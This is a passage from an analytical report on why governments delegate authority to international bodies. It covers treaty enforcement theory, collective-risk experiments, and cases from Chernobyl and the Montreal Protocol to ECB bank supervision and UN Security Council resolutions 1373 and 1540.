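Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney, who edited *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), treated an international body as an agent that states hire. States may want its expertise, a neutral referee for their disputes, or a way to commit themselves to a policy that later governments will find hard to reverse. The agent may pursue its own aims, but states can limit that risk with a narrow mandate, regular reports, control of appointments and budgets, and the threat of taking the authority back.

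Hawkins and his co-editors expected governments to delegate less when they want different things, or when a body's voting rules do not match its members' power. The UN Charter fits the second expectation, since its founders did not give enforcement power to the General Assembly, where small states could outvote large ones.

Karen Alter, who studies international courts, objected that some bodies are trustees rather than agents. Governments appoint judges for their independence, so a judge who followed their instructions would be no use to them. Inspectors are somewhere in between, because other states will believe a finding about a hidden laboratory only if no government dictated it.

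The hiring model also leaves out the danger that one of the employers will misuse the organization, which matters a great deal for weapons. American intelligence used the UN commission in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. Stricter control of international officials would not necessarily have protected Iraq, because the most influential government was misusing the inspections.

### Deep commitments and punishment

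By the early 1990s some scholars of international law believed that enforcement hardly mattered. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states mostly keep their treaties, and that violations usually result from unclear wording, a lack of money or skill, or changed circumstances. They recommended advice, assistance and openness rather than punishment, which they considered costly and often unfair, since only powerful states can impose it.

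Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states complied well with treaties but thought this proved little. A school orchestra that stops rehearsing, they argued, may make no more mistakes than before if it also switches to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they may choose ones that require little of them.

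On this argument, the most important feature of a treaty is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Downs and his co-authors illustrated this with two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff. To sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, each country needs to threaten only two periods of retaliation. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Even a threat never to cooperate again can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper treaties need heavier punishment regardless.

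Arms control before the late 1980s was mostly shallow by this measure. The American–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. Its successor, signed in 1979, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. Trade rules became deeper, and enforcement became stronger with them. Under the old trade agreement, either party to a dispute could block a ruling. In the World Trade Organization, which replaced it in 1995, a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. The diplomats who designed snapback for Iran reversed the voting rule in a similar way.

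Some deep agreements have had little formal enforcement, such as the 1987 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. Downs and colleagues argue that the Soviet system was already changing, so it is hard to know what the Soviet Union would have done without a treaty. The same doubt applies to the Chemical Weapons Convention, because in 1985, years before the convention, the US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile.

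Fearon's objection is harder to answer. If poor enforcement were costing states large benefits, their leaders should have been unhappy about it and looked for better enforcement. Downs and his co-authors did not show that American or Soviet leaders felt this way.

Penalties also have to be believable. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect negotiations. This account is partisan, but the Security Council's empty threat to Syria is a similar case. A government deciding whether to cheat will pay more attention to how past violations were handled than to the wording of a resolution.

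### Lasting agreements are harder to reach

Keohane thought cooperation was easier when governments expected to deal with each other for a long time. Fearon agreed that this helps them enforce an agreement, but pointed out that they first have to choose one of many possible agreements. The longer the agreement will last, the more its terms matter, and the more reason each government has to hold out for better ones.

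Suppose, for example, that better terms would bring a government 1 unit of benefit a year, while each year without any agreement would lose it 10. If the agreement will last five years, the better terms are worth 5 in total, which is less than the government would lose from a year's delay. If it will last fifty years, they are worth 50, so the government could hold out for nearly five years and still gain overall.

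Fearon finds this pattern in the early Cold War. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He called the American lead a source of bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles accepted the cost of the arms race because he expected the Soviet Union to give in first. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concludes instead that most American officials preferred the race to any agreement they could imagine, which would mean there was nothing to bargain over.

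Fearon admits that he could not properly test his theory because it is hard to measure how much leaders value the future. In related work on bargaining, Tingley argues that a state that expects to weaken has more reason to fight now if it cares about the future. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Perry World House applies the bargaining problem to the present and judges that rivals are not seriously open to a deal even in principle, so debates about verification may be premature.

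A permanent world authority would be an extreme case. The stronger and longer-lasting governments expected it to be, the harder they would bargain over its voting rules. But in talks among many states, the others may go ahead without a government that holds out, and that risk puts pressure on any state whose consent is not essential. The five permanent members of the Security Council face no such pressure over amendments to the UN Charter, because these require their consent.

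### Inspection that reveals too much

A state can retaliate against cheating only if it knows about it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why governments do not let in enough inspectors to make cheating visible. In their model, one state can secretly build weapons and another can monitor it. The monitoring state offers the other better terms in their dispute in return for a promise not to arm. If it detects cheating, it withdraws those terms and can attack or build weapons itself.

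The agreement's inspections must be likely enough to catch violations to deter cheating, but they must not reveal so much about a state's defences, leadership or weaknesses that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Suppose inspections have to catch 70 percent of violations to deter cheating, but catching more than 50 percent would expose enough targets to make an attack tempting. Then no level of inspection is acceptable to both states.

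Coe and Vaynman prove that without this side effect, the two states could always find a workable agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting side would be no worse off militarily than without an agreement, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

Their historical cases include Iraq, where Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors partly because he expected the United States to use what they learned to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspection of its forces because it feared revealing how weak they were, and France would not accept broad limits without inspection. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. These arms races account for nearly 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries.

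Inspections can expose a state's secrets, and how severe this problem is depends on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask how easily an inspector can tell a military use from a civilian one, and how widely the technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Technologies are hardest to control when the two uses look alike, so that inspectors need to see more, and the technology is widespread, so that inspections expose more secrets.

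Other scholars blame domestic politics, since hawks can defeat a treaty that both governments would accept. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks succeed because the available monitoring is too weak to reassure anyone. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role in her explanation. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), her book argues that a change of leader or social unrest can create enough uncertainty to make rivals consider arms control.

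The model fits two rivals better than it fits the United Nations, because a state that catches its rival cheating can decide by itself how to respond, while the Security Council has to vote. Better evidence against North Korea in 1993 would probably not have changed China's opposition to sanctions.

### One government's calculation

A simple calculation combines these arguments. A government's yearly gain from joining an authority is the yearly risk of a catastrophe, times the loss the catastrophe would cause, times the share of the risk that joining removes. The numbers below are invented, and gains and losses are in arbitrary units. The catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, and joining removes half the risk. The government weighs the gain against a yearly loss of sovereignty valued at 3 and a 1 percent chance that someone abuses the authority's power, which would cause the government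 a loss of 400.

| Each year | Ordinary state, before a disaster | Ordinary state, after a disaster | Leading state, after a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Gain from joining | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Sovereignty cost | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expected cost of abuse | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Advantage it gives up | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Net result | −2: refuses | +8: joins | −4: refuses |

An ordinary state joins once it puts the yearly risk above 1.4 percent. The leading state, which would give up a technological or military lead, joins only once it puts the risk above 3.8 percent. The same disaster can therefore persuade most governments but not the leading state, whose agreement matters most. A disaster may also make the technology look more useful, as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. If it doubled the value of the lead to 24, the leading state would refuse until it put the risk above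 6.2 percent.

Keeping a veto would reduce the danger of abuse but weaken the authority. Suppose a veto removed all the expected harm from abuse but left the authority able to remove only a tenth of the risk. Even after the disaster, the ordinary state would gain 3 and give up 3, so it would have no reason to join.

The calculation also assumes that the risk falls mainly because this state joins. If other members already removed most of the risk, and joining removed only another 5 percent of it, the gain after the disaster would be 1.5. The state would do better to stay out and benefit from the protection the others provide. If every government reasoned like this, there would be no authority. Experimenters have studied this problem by giving people real money to lose.

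### Groups facing a shared loss

In 2008 the German biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment with 30 groups of six students. Each student had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, its members lost all their remaining money with a probability that varied between groups.

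| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Average left for someone who paid nothing and whose group failed | Left for someone who paid a fair share and whose group succeeded | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

A higher risk helped, as it does in the government's calculation. But each member had to trust the others to pay, and half the groups failed even when success would have left the average player with five times as much as doing nothing.

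Milinski's students knew exactly how much they had to collect. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, published in 2012 by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, studied how uncertainty affects cooperation. Cooperation collapsed when people were uncertain where the danger began, but uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did little harm.

They then tested how much uncertainty a group can tolerate, in an experiment that Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) describe in detail in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Groups of ten bought chips to prevent a disaster. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Players could announce non-binding targets and pledges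 beforehand. Ten groups played each version of the threshold.

The middle column of this table shows what one more €1 chip was worth to its buyer when the group's total was already in the danger range.

| Threshold | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it is the 150th chip | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | About €1.55 | 40% |
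| Between 140 and 160 | About €0.80 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | About €0.55 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | About €0.20 | 0% |

With a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200, each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by about one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, who also receives the 5-cent payment. The ten players together gain €2 from a chip that costs €1, but the buyer loses 80 cents, so nobody wants to buy it. When the threshold is known, a player who holds back the last chip needed to reach it saves €1 but loses €15. Groups cooperated only in the two versions where buying the extra chip could leave the buyer better off.

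This matters for catastrophic technologies because nobody knows how many laboratories or warheads are too many. A warning shot might reduce the uncertainty. Hurlstone and colleagues tested the effect of warnings in an experiment with 240 people, who played Milinski's game in groups of six for up to $40 each. When the groups knew that the target was $120, 90 percent reached it. When they knew only that it was between $0 and $240, 30 percent collected $120. Other groups started with the same wide range and got an unexpected warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 hardly helped, with 40 percent of groups collecting $120. One that narrowed it to $108–132 raised the figure to 70 percent.

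That last improvement could be due to chance, since there were only ten groups of each kind, but contributions were clearly higher after the narrow warning. Even with that warning, only 20 percent of the groups collected the $132, or $22 a person, that would have made them completely safe. So a vague warning may do little, and even a precise one may produce less effort than safety requires. Accidents that only add to the uncertainty can reduce cooperation. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews experiments in which random shocks hit a group's resources, and finds that cooperation fell in all but one of them.

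Talking can help unequal players. In an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues, the rules made three of six players pay the maximum in the opening rounds and the other three pay nothing. The players who had kept their money went on contributing much less unless the group could exchange pledges. Pledges let these richer players signal that they would make up the difference, and many more groups then avoided the loss.

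Experiments like these isolate causes well, because the experimenter changes one number and any difference between groups probably comes from that change. They are much less useful for predicting how often governments will cooperate. The students play for small sums for an afternoon and don't answer to an army, a parliament or voters, as ministers do. They also all believe the experimenter about the risk, whereas rival governments may dispute it or suspect each other of exaggerating.

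The games also leave out most of what makes delegation difficult. The students decided whether to pay towards a common goal, which is only part of what a state decides when it accepts inspectors or sanctions. No player could gain an advantage over the others by building something dangerous, no player had to let a rival inspect their property, and the group could not create an authority with power to punish.

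### Conditions to look for in the cases

The theories and experiments suggest eight conditions that could make delegation more likely. Each can be checked against what governments did.

- **High perceived risk.** Governments whose consent is necessary believe that the danger is serious and that it threatens them too. A grant of strong powers while leaders thought the risk was small would count against this.
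- **A clear danger line.** States agree on which activity or quantity is too dangerous, so each can see that its own restraint matters.
- **A warning that does not advertise the weapon.** A smaller disaster raises fear of the technology more than it raises the technology's value. The timing of proposals and votes can show whether the event made a difference.
- **No large lead to give up.** No state able to block the agreement would lose an important advantage, or the others compensate it for the loss.
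- **Inspection that protects other secrets.** Inspectors can find violations without exposing military sites or valuable commercial knowledge.
- **Limits on abuse.** States can restrict the authority's mandate, choose its leaders or withdraw, and no single member can turn it against the rest. If states accept broad, permanent powers without such limits, this condition is less important than Abbott and Snidal's argument implies.
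- **Punishment that matches the commitment.** The more a treaty asks states to give up, the heavier and more dependable the penalties are. The response to the first serious violation is the best test.
- **A cost for holding out.** Willing states can go ahead without a reluctant one, and staying outside costs it trade, assistance or influence.

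## From 1986: rules made after accidents and the ozone hole

Governments have also handed over some authority in fields where few were seeking a military lead, including nuclear power, refrigeration, air travel, shipping and banking. Because fewer secrets are at stake, these cases are a fairly good test of how much authority governments will give up after a disaster. The results range from a promise to warn neighbouring countries to a central bank that can close banks in other countries.

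### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, radioactive dust on a worker's shoes set off an alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away. Swedish officials traced the dust to the Soviet Union, whose government at first denied knowing of any accident. Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences that evening. Neighbouring Poland began giving children protective iodine only on 29 April.

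Five months after the explosion, a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency's members adopted two conventions, according to IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. That convention requires a state to immediately tell the agency and any country at risk about an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. The second, IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, covers emergency help but lets each state decide whether to give any, and on what terms.

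The notification convention needed the consent of only three states and took effect the next month. It now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Agreement was quick because giving a warning is a small burden for a government, and because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had proposed an alert system in May to repair his country's reputation. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon remains voluntary, though the five nuclear powers said they would report one.

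All this is on the lowest step of the ladder of powers. The IAEA cannot search for an accident that a state conceals, and a state that stays silent faces no penalty. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that had probably come from a Russian reprocessing complex in the Urals. Russia denied responsibility and faced no consequences. The levels in Europe were harmless, so the duty to notify may not have applied.

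### Why reactor standards stayed advisory

The IAEA has published reactor safety standards for decades, but governments do not have to follow them. A 1991 IAEA conference declared that safety should be "primarily enforced at national levels". The Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, followed this approach. According to its preamble, reproduced in Centre for International Law's *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2019), parties commit to "fundamental safety principles" instead of detailed standards. For example, they must have a safety law and an independent regulator, but the convention does not specify how thick a reactor's containment should be.

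One reason was that governments did not want to share legal responsibility for licensing plants and shutting them down, which belongs to national regulators. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1993), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, gives another reason: the drafters wanted to attract countries whose Soviet-designed reactors lacked basic safety features. Strict standards would have made many of these reactors illegal immediately, and those countries would probably have stayed out.

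The convention relies on peer review. Every three years each party writes a report on its civil nuclear power plants, the other parties send it written questions, and they discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. Nobody visits the plants to check whether the reports are true, and the only sanction is embarrassment. A government with a poor regulator may find the criticism uncomfortable, and its own engineers can use it to ask for money.

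The Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 gave governments another chance to strengthen the rules. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, suggested that international experts check one reactor in ten at random, but governments made such visits voluntary. Switzerland then proposed amending the convention to require upgrades to old plants where practicable. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

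The European Union got much more from Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia, three of the countries the drafters had been worried about. They wanted to join its market and existing members could keep them out, so the EU could make closing old Soviet-designed reactors a condition of membership. It also helped pay for the closures. The three countries shut eight reactors between 2002 and 2009, including two of the Chernobyl type.

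### Ozone and the change of mind in industry

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 made access to markets part of a worldwide treaty. It covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals. CFCs are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States and some other countries restricted CFCs in spray cans over the next few years. In March 1985 states signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research but set no limits on CFCs.

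Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1970s. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (2026) describes the discovery as a shock to scientists. Nobody had predicted a hole over Antarctica, and researchers were still establishing that CFCs had caused it when diplomats finished the treaty in September 1987. The finding made people more afraid of CFCs without making the chemicals more attractive to own, whereas Hiroshima made nuclear weapons both more feared and more attractive.

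DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had opposed regulation and largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980. In 1986 it began to support international limits. It expected the United States to regulate anyway, because of a lawsuit and pressure from Congress, and it preferred rules that also bound its European competitors. Substitutes would sell at a higher price, and DuPont was well placed to make them. It still resisted a complete ban until March 1988, when a scientific panel confirmed that ozone was declining well beyond Antarctica. Within weeks the company announced it would stop making CFCs.

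American government analysts estimated that the treaty's benefits to the United States, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, were more than a hundred times the cost. The country would have benefited even by acting alone. The largest producer was therefore willing to lead, which makes the ozone treaty an easier case than any treaty on weapons.

### A vote that binds the losers

The protocol needed ratification by eleven states that together used at least two-thirds of the world's controlled chemicals. It took effect in January 1989. At first it required industrial countries only to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of halons, which are used to fight fires. Scientists already suspected that these limits were too weak, but the treaty included a way to tighten them.

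Members can "adjust" the limits on any chemical that the treaty already covers. They must first try for consensus, and if that fails they can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting, according to the text published by Japan's economy ministry, METI. The decision binds every member, normally six months after formal notice, under the clause quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. No parliament has to ratify it, and a government that cannot accept it can only leave the treaty.

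The original rule also required the winning side to account for at least half of the members' total consumption, which favoured rich countries. An amendment adopted in London in 1990, which the UN's Ozone Secretariat reproduces, replaced that requirement with a majority of developing countries and a majority of the other members. If 150 members vote and 110 of them are developing countries, a tighter limit needs 100 votes in favour, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from the other 40. Either group can therefore block a change, but no single government can.

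In practice members have made their adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote probably helps them agree, since a government that holds out may lose anyway. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. Adding a new chemical is harder because it takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Members used an amendment in Kigali in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate.

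Under the two-thirds rule, states pool more sovereignty than under almost any other worldwide treaty. Governments accepted it for a short list of chemicals, with expert panels reporting at least every four years, so they knew roughly what they could lose.

### Trade limits and a fund

From 1990, members could not import the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty. The original wording, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, also barred developing members from exporting the chemicals to non-members from 1993 and provided for a ban on importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these limits by showing that it complied with the controls.

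Countries that stayed out had an advantage at first, because factories could move there and keep selling cheap CFCs. The trade rules turned this into a disadvantage, since the market left to outsiders shrank as more countries joined. South Korea, a large exporter of appliances and cars, joined in 1992 partly to protect its trade.

Threats alone would not have brought in China and India, which had huge home markets and expected hundreds of millions of people to buy their first refrigerator. They objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. Developing countries already had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members added a fund to cover those countries' additional costs. It started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised $80 million more if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee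 that runs the fund.

Members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029 at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, including $335 million carried over, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil’s HVACR sector* (2026) reports that their expert panel had estimated that $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion was needed. The agreed sum is between 40 and 54 percent of that estimate, and poorer members may use the shortfall as an excuse for delay.

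### What the protocol achieved

Every state has ratified the protocol, and members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. The amount of these substances high above Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), by about 230 scientists, projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. It also estimates that the protocol will prevent 0.5 to 1°C of global warming by mid-century, compared with unchecked growth in the chemicals. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

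The ozone hole's size in a single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual winds around Antarctica, and its scientists think the hole would have been even larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

Russia was the first big violator. In 1995 it announced that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The other members restricted its exports and made financial help depend on progress. Foreign donors paid to close its plants, which stopped production by the end of 2000. A committee still handles such cases, usually by agreeing on a plan with the country concerned. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that members adopted nine of the committee's proposed decisions in November 2025.

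In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which should have been falling, had risen since about 2012. Air samples from South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China, where foam manufacturers were using the banned gas. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions dropped sharply. Other countries could detect the violation from gas that drifted across the border, so no international inspector had to enter a Chinese factory.

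Monitoring is still patchy, however. Emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, may be eight times what scientists expected from reported data. At Kigali in 2026 members could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. They have also kept a large exemption for chemicals that factories use up in making other products. The original assumption was that 0.5 percent of these chemicals would leak. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.6 percent leaks, and that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by seven years.

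### Keeping unsafe aircraft and ships out

Airlines and shipowners need to use other countries' airports and harbours. A state that controls one can refuse entry on its own territory, without anyone's permission. International bodies write the common standards, and national officials enforce them:

| | Who checks | Who can be shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Flights to the United States | The Federal Aviation Administration assesses the foreign country's aviation regulator | Airlines from a country that fails cannot add routes |
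| Flights to the European Union | The European Commission, with national experts | Named airlines, or every airline that a country licenses |
| Ships in European and Canadian ports | Port inspectors, who share their records | A defective ship cannot leave until repaired, and repeat offenders lose access |

Each arrangement followed a disaster. The American programme began in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. The European blacklist dates from 2005, a year after an Egyptian charter plane crashed into the Red Sea with more than 130 French tourists aboard. Their families learned afterwards that Switzerland had already banned the airline. European governments organized joint port inspections in 1982, after the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany and covered the beaches there with oil.

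The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, has audited national aviation regulators since 1999 but cannot ground a plane. Under its 1944 founding treaty, states must recognize each other's safety certificates only if these meet the agency's minimum standards, so any government has a legal reason to turn away an airline whose certificates fall short. The threat works on large countries too. The United States downgraded India's safety rating in 2014 and Mexico's in 2021. Both countries changed their oversight and regained their ratings, India after about fourteen months and Mexico after a little over two years.

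Port inspectors also apply a safety convention's standards to ships from countries that have not joined it. One large market can set the standard for everyone. After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress required new tankers visiting American ports to have double hulls. The International Maritime Organization adopted a similar worldwide rule two years after Congress acted, since owners had little use for ships that could not enter American ports.

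Exclusion from a market works less well against those who can do without it. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers, many with doubtful insurance or false flags, have carried Russian oil to buyers in Asia while avoiding Western ports. In 2022, Russian airlines lost most of their Western routes and their legal supply of spare parts, but they kept flying at home and to friendly countries.

### The euro area gives up its bank supervisors

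Bank supervision is an unusually sensitive power because supervisors see confidential accounts and can ruin politically connected owners. Euro-area governments nevertheless transferred much of it to the European Central Bank (ECB). The financial crisis of 2008 had led only to a coordinating agency. The decisive event came in June 2012, when Spain asked its partners for up to €100 billion to rescue its banks and investors doubted that the euro would survive. On 29 June the area's leaders agreed to create a single supervisor, and the ECB began supervising banks in November 2014.

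The ECB directly supervises just over 110 large banks, which hold about four-fifths of the euro area's banking assets. It can send inspectors, demand more capital, remove managers, impose fines and withdraw a bank's licence. Its supervisory board generally decides by simple majority, so a government cannot veto action against its own country's bank. On the ladder of powers, the ECB collects information, inspects, judges and punishes, though it does so to companies, not states.

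Three circumstances made this possible. First, a suitable institution already existed, and the European Union's treaties allowed governments to give it supervisory tasks by a unanimous vote, without a treaty amendment. Second, creditors had leverage, because Germany and other lenders would not let the common rescue fund put money directly into banks until someone other than the national supervisors supervised the banks. Third, the losses were shared, since savers were moving deposits out of Spain and Greece, and a collapse of the euro would have hurt German banks and exporters.

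Governments withheld the concessions they found hardest to make. National authorities still supervise most small banks day to day, as Germany had insisted for its local savings banks, and there is no common deposit insurance. The rescue fund has never used its power to put money directly into a bank. Spain and others therefore permanently gave up supervisory powers in return for a promise that was mostly not kept, though the agreement helped calm investors.

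The new system faced early tests in June 2017. The ECB declared that Spain's Banco Popular was failing, and another European agency sold it overnight for one euro, wiping out its shareholders. Later that month the ECB declared that two banks in north-eastern Italy were failing too. The Italian government wound them up under national law, providing about €5 billion in cash and up to €12 billion in guarantees, which protected many creditors. Both countries accepted the ECB's judgment that the banks were failing, but the Italian government still decided who would bear the losses in Italy.

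### Would this work for military technology?

Most of these arrangements exclude the armed forces. The aviation treaty does not apply to military aircraft, the main shipping conventions exempt warships, and the Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only civil power plants on land. Governments accepted outside checks on airliners partly because their military aircraft would not be checked.

The ozone treaty is a partial exception. Armed forces used CFCs to clean electronics and halons to put out fires in aircraft and tanks. They gave up the CFCs once engineers had shown that substitutes cleaned as well, but kept stockpiles of halons, which were harder to replace. This suggests that states can accept controls on something their armed forces use as long as they lose no fighting power, but nuclear arsenals have no substitute that would meet this condition.

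Market exclusion also depends on the technology's owner wanting to sell something or go somewhere. It works on airlines because they earn nothing from a plane that cannot land, but it is weaker against a secret weapon, which is useful without ever crossing a border. Restricting the supplies needed to build such a weapon works better, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's trade limits and the Nuclear Suppliers Group show, but only if few countries make those supplies and they agree to withhold them. Even then, a determined state may learn to make its own.

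In the invented calculation for a leading state, joining an authority after a disaster left that state 4 units a year worse off, mainly because it gave up an advantage worth 12. It would still join if staying out meant losing trade worth more than 4 units a year. But if the disaster doubled the value of its advantage, the lost trade would have to exceed 16. Countries that excluded it would lose trade too, and they are less likely to accept that when the excluded state is one of the world's largest economies.

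The euro-area method would be even harder to copy. Spain needed money from governments that were not its enemies and would have suffered if it collapsed. Rival military powers rarely depend on each other's loans, and one may gain from the other's weakness. A poorer state might still accept inspection in exchange for aid or access to technology, as many did when they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea, however, has so far chosen to keep its nuclear weapons despite twenty years of UN sanctions.

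## From 2001: the Security Council as lawmaker

The Security Council can bind all UN members in one vote, whereas even the Montreal Protocol took two decades to bring in every country. For most of its history, the Council used this power in particular crises, as when it ordered Iraq to disarm. In 2001 it began to make general rules, with no end date, about what every state must forbid on its own territory.

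### Resolution 1373, adopted in three minutes

On 11 September 2001 members of al-Qaeda, an Islamist group based in Afghanistan, hijacked four American airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Seventeen days later the Security Council met at 10:50 in the evening, unanimously adopted resolution 1373 and adjourned at 10:53, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). It orders every state to:

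- make financing terrorism a crime
- freeze the assets of terrorists and their helpers without delay
- deny terrorists safe haven, and stop them from using its territory against other states
- bring terrorists to justice and help other states investigate them
- control its borders and identity papers well enough to stop terrorists from travelling.

The resolution invokes Chapter VII of the Charter without naming an article. Lawyers usually place it under Article 41, which covers measures short of force. The resolution uses "decides" for orders and "calls upon" for softer requests, such as that states join the treaties on terrorism and report on their progress.

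Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, notes that resolution 1373 drew on a recent treaty against financing terrorism. Only four states had ratified that treaty by 11 September, so the Council was imposing on all states rules that few had accepted. The Council did not define terrorism, which made agreement easier but left each government to decide whom the rules covered. Some governments used the rules to justify harsh laws against domestic opponents.

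A Counter-Terrorism Committee, made up of all fifteen Council members, monitors compliance with the resolution, which asked states to report within 90 days. By mid-2003 every UN member had sent at least one report. Since 2005 the committee's expert staff have visited countries to examine their laws, border posts and banking rules, but only when the government agrees. The staff can recommend changes and arrange training but cannot impose penalties.

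The Council has never punished a state for not carrying out the resolution. In May 2011 American forces killed al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, in a Pakistani garrison town where he had lived for years. Pakistan denied knowing he was there. The Council welcomed the news of his death but took no action over the ban on safe havens.

Stronger pressure has come from outside the United Nations. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that sets standards against money laundering, publishes a list of countries with weak controls. Banks are wary of dealing with those countries. Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022 and passed a series of laws to get off it. As with unsafe airlines, the threat of losing business had more effect than a duty to report.

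### The Khan network and resolution 1540

In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked the Council to make all states outlaw the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The next month, German and Italian authorities stopped the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, and found centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia. The parts belonged to a smuggling network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. He had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

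The network exposed a gap in the weapons treaties, which mainly bind governments and contain much less about private dealers. Bush had already made his request before the discovery, but the network gave supporters a vivid example. So did the train bombings that killed more than 190 people in Madrid in March 2004, while diplomats were still negotiating.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) forbids states to help any non-state group obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Each state must pass and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit such groups from making, owning or moving these weapons. It must also track and guard dangerous materials, and control its borders and exports. The resolution does not define what counts as effective.

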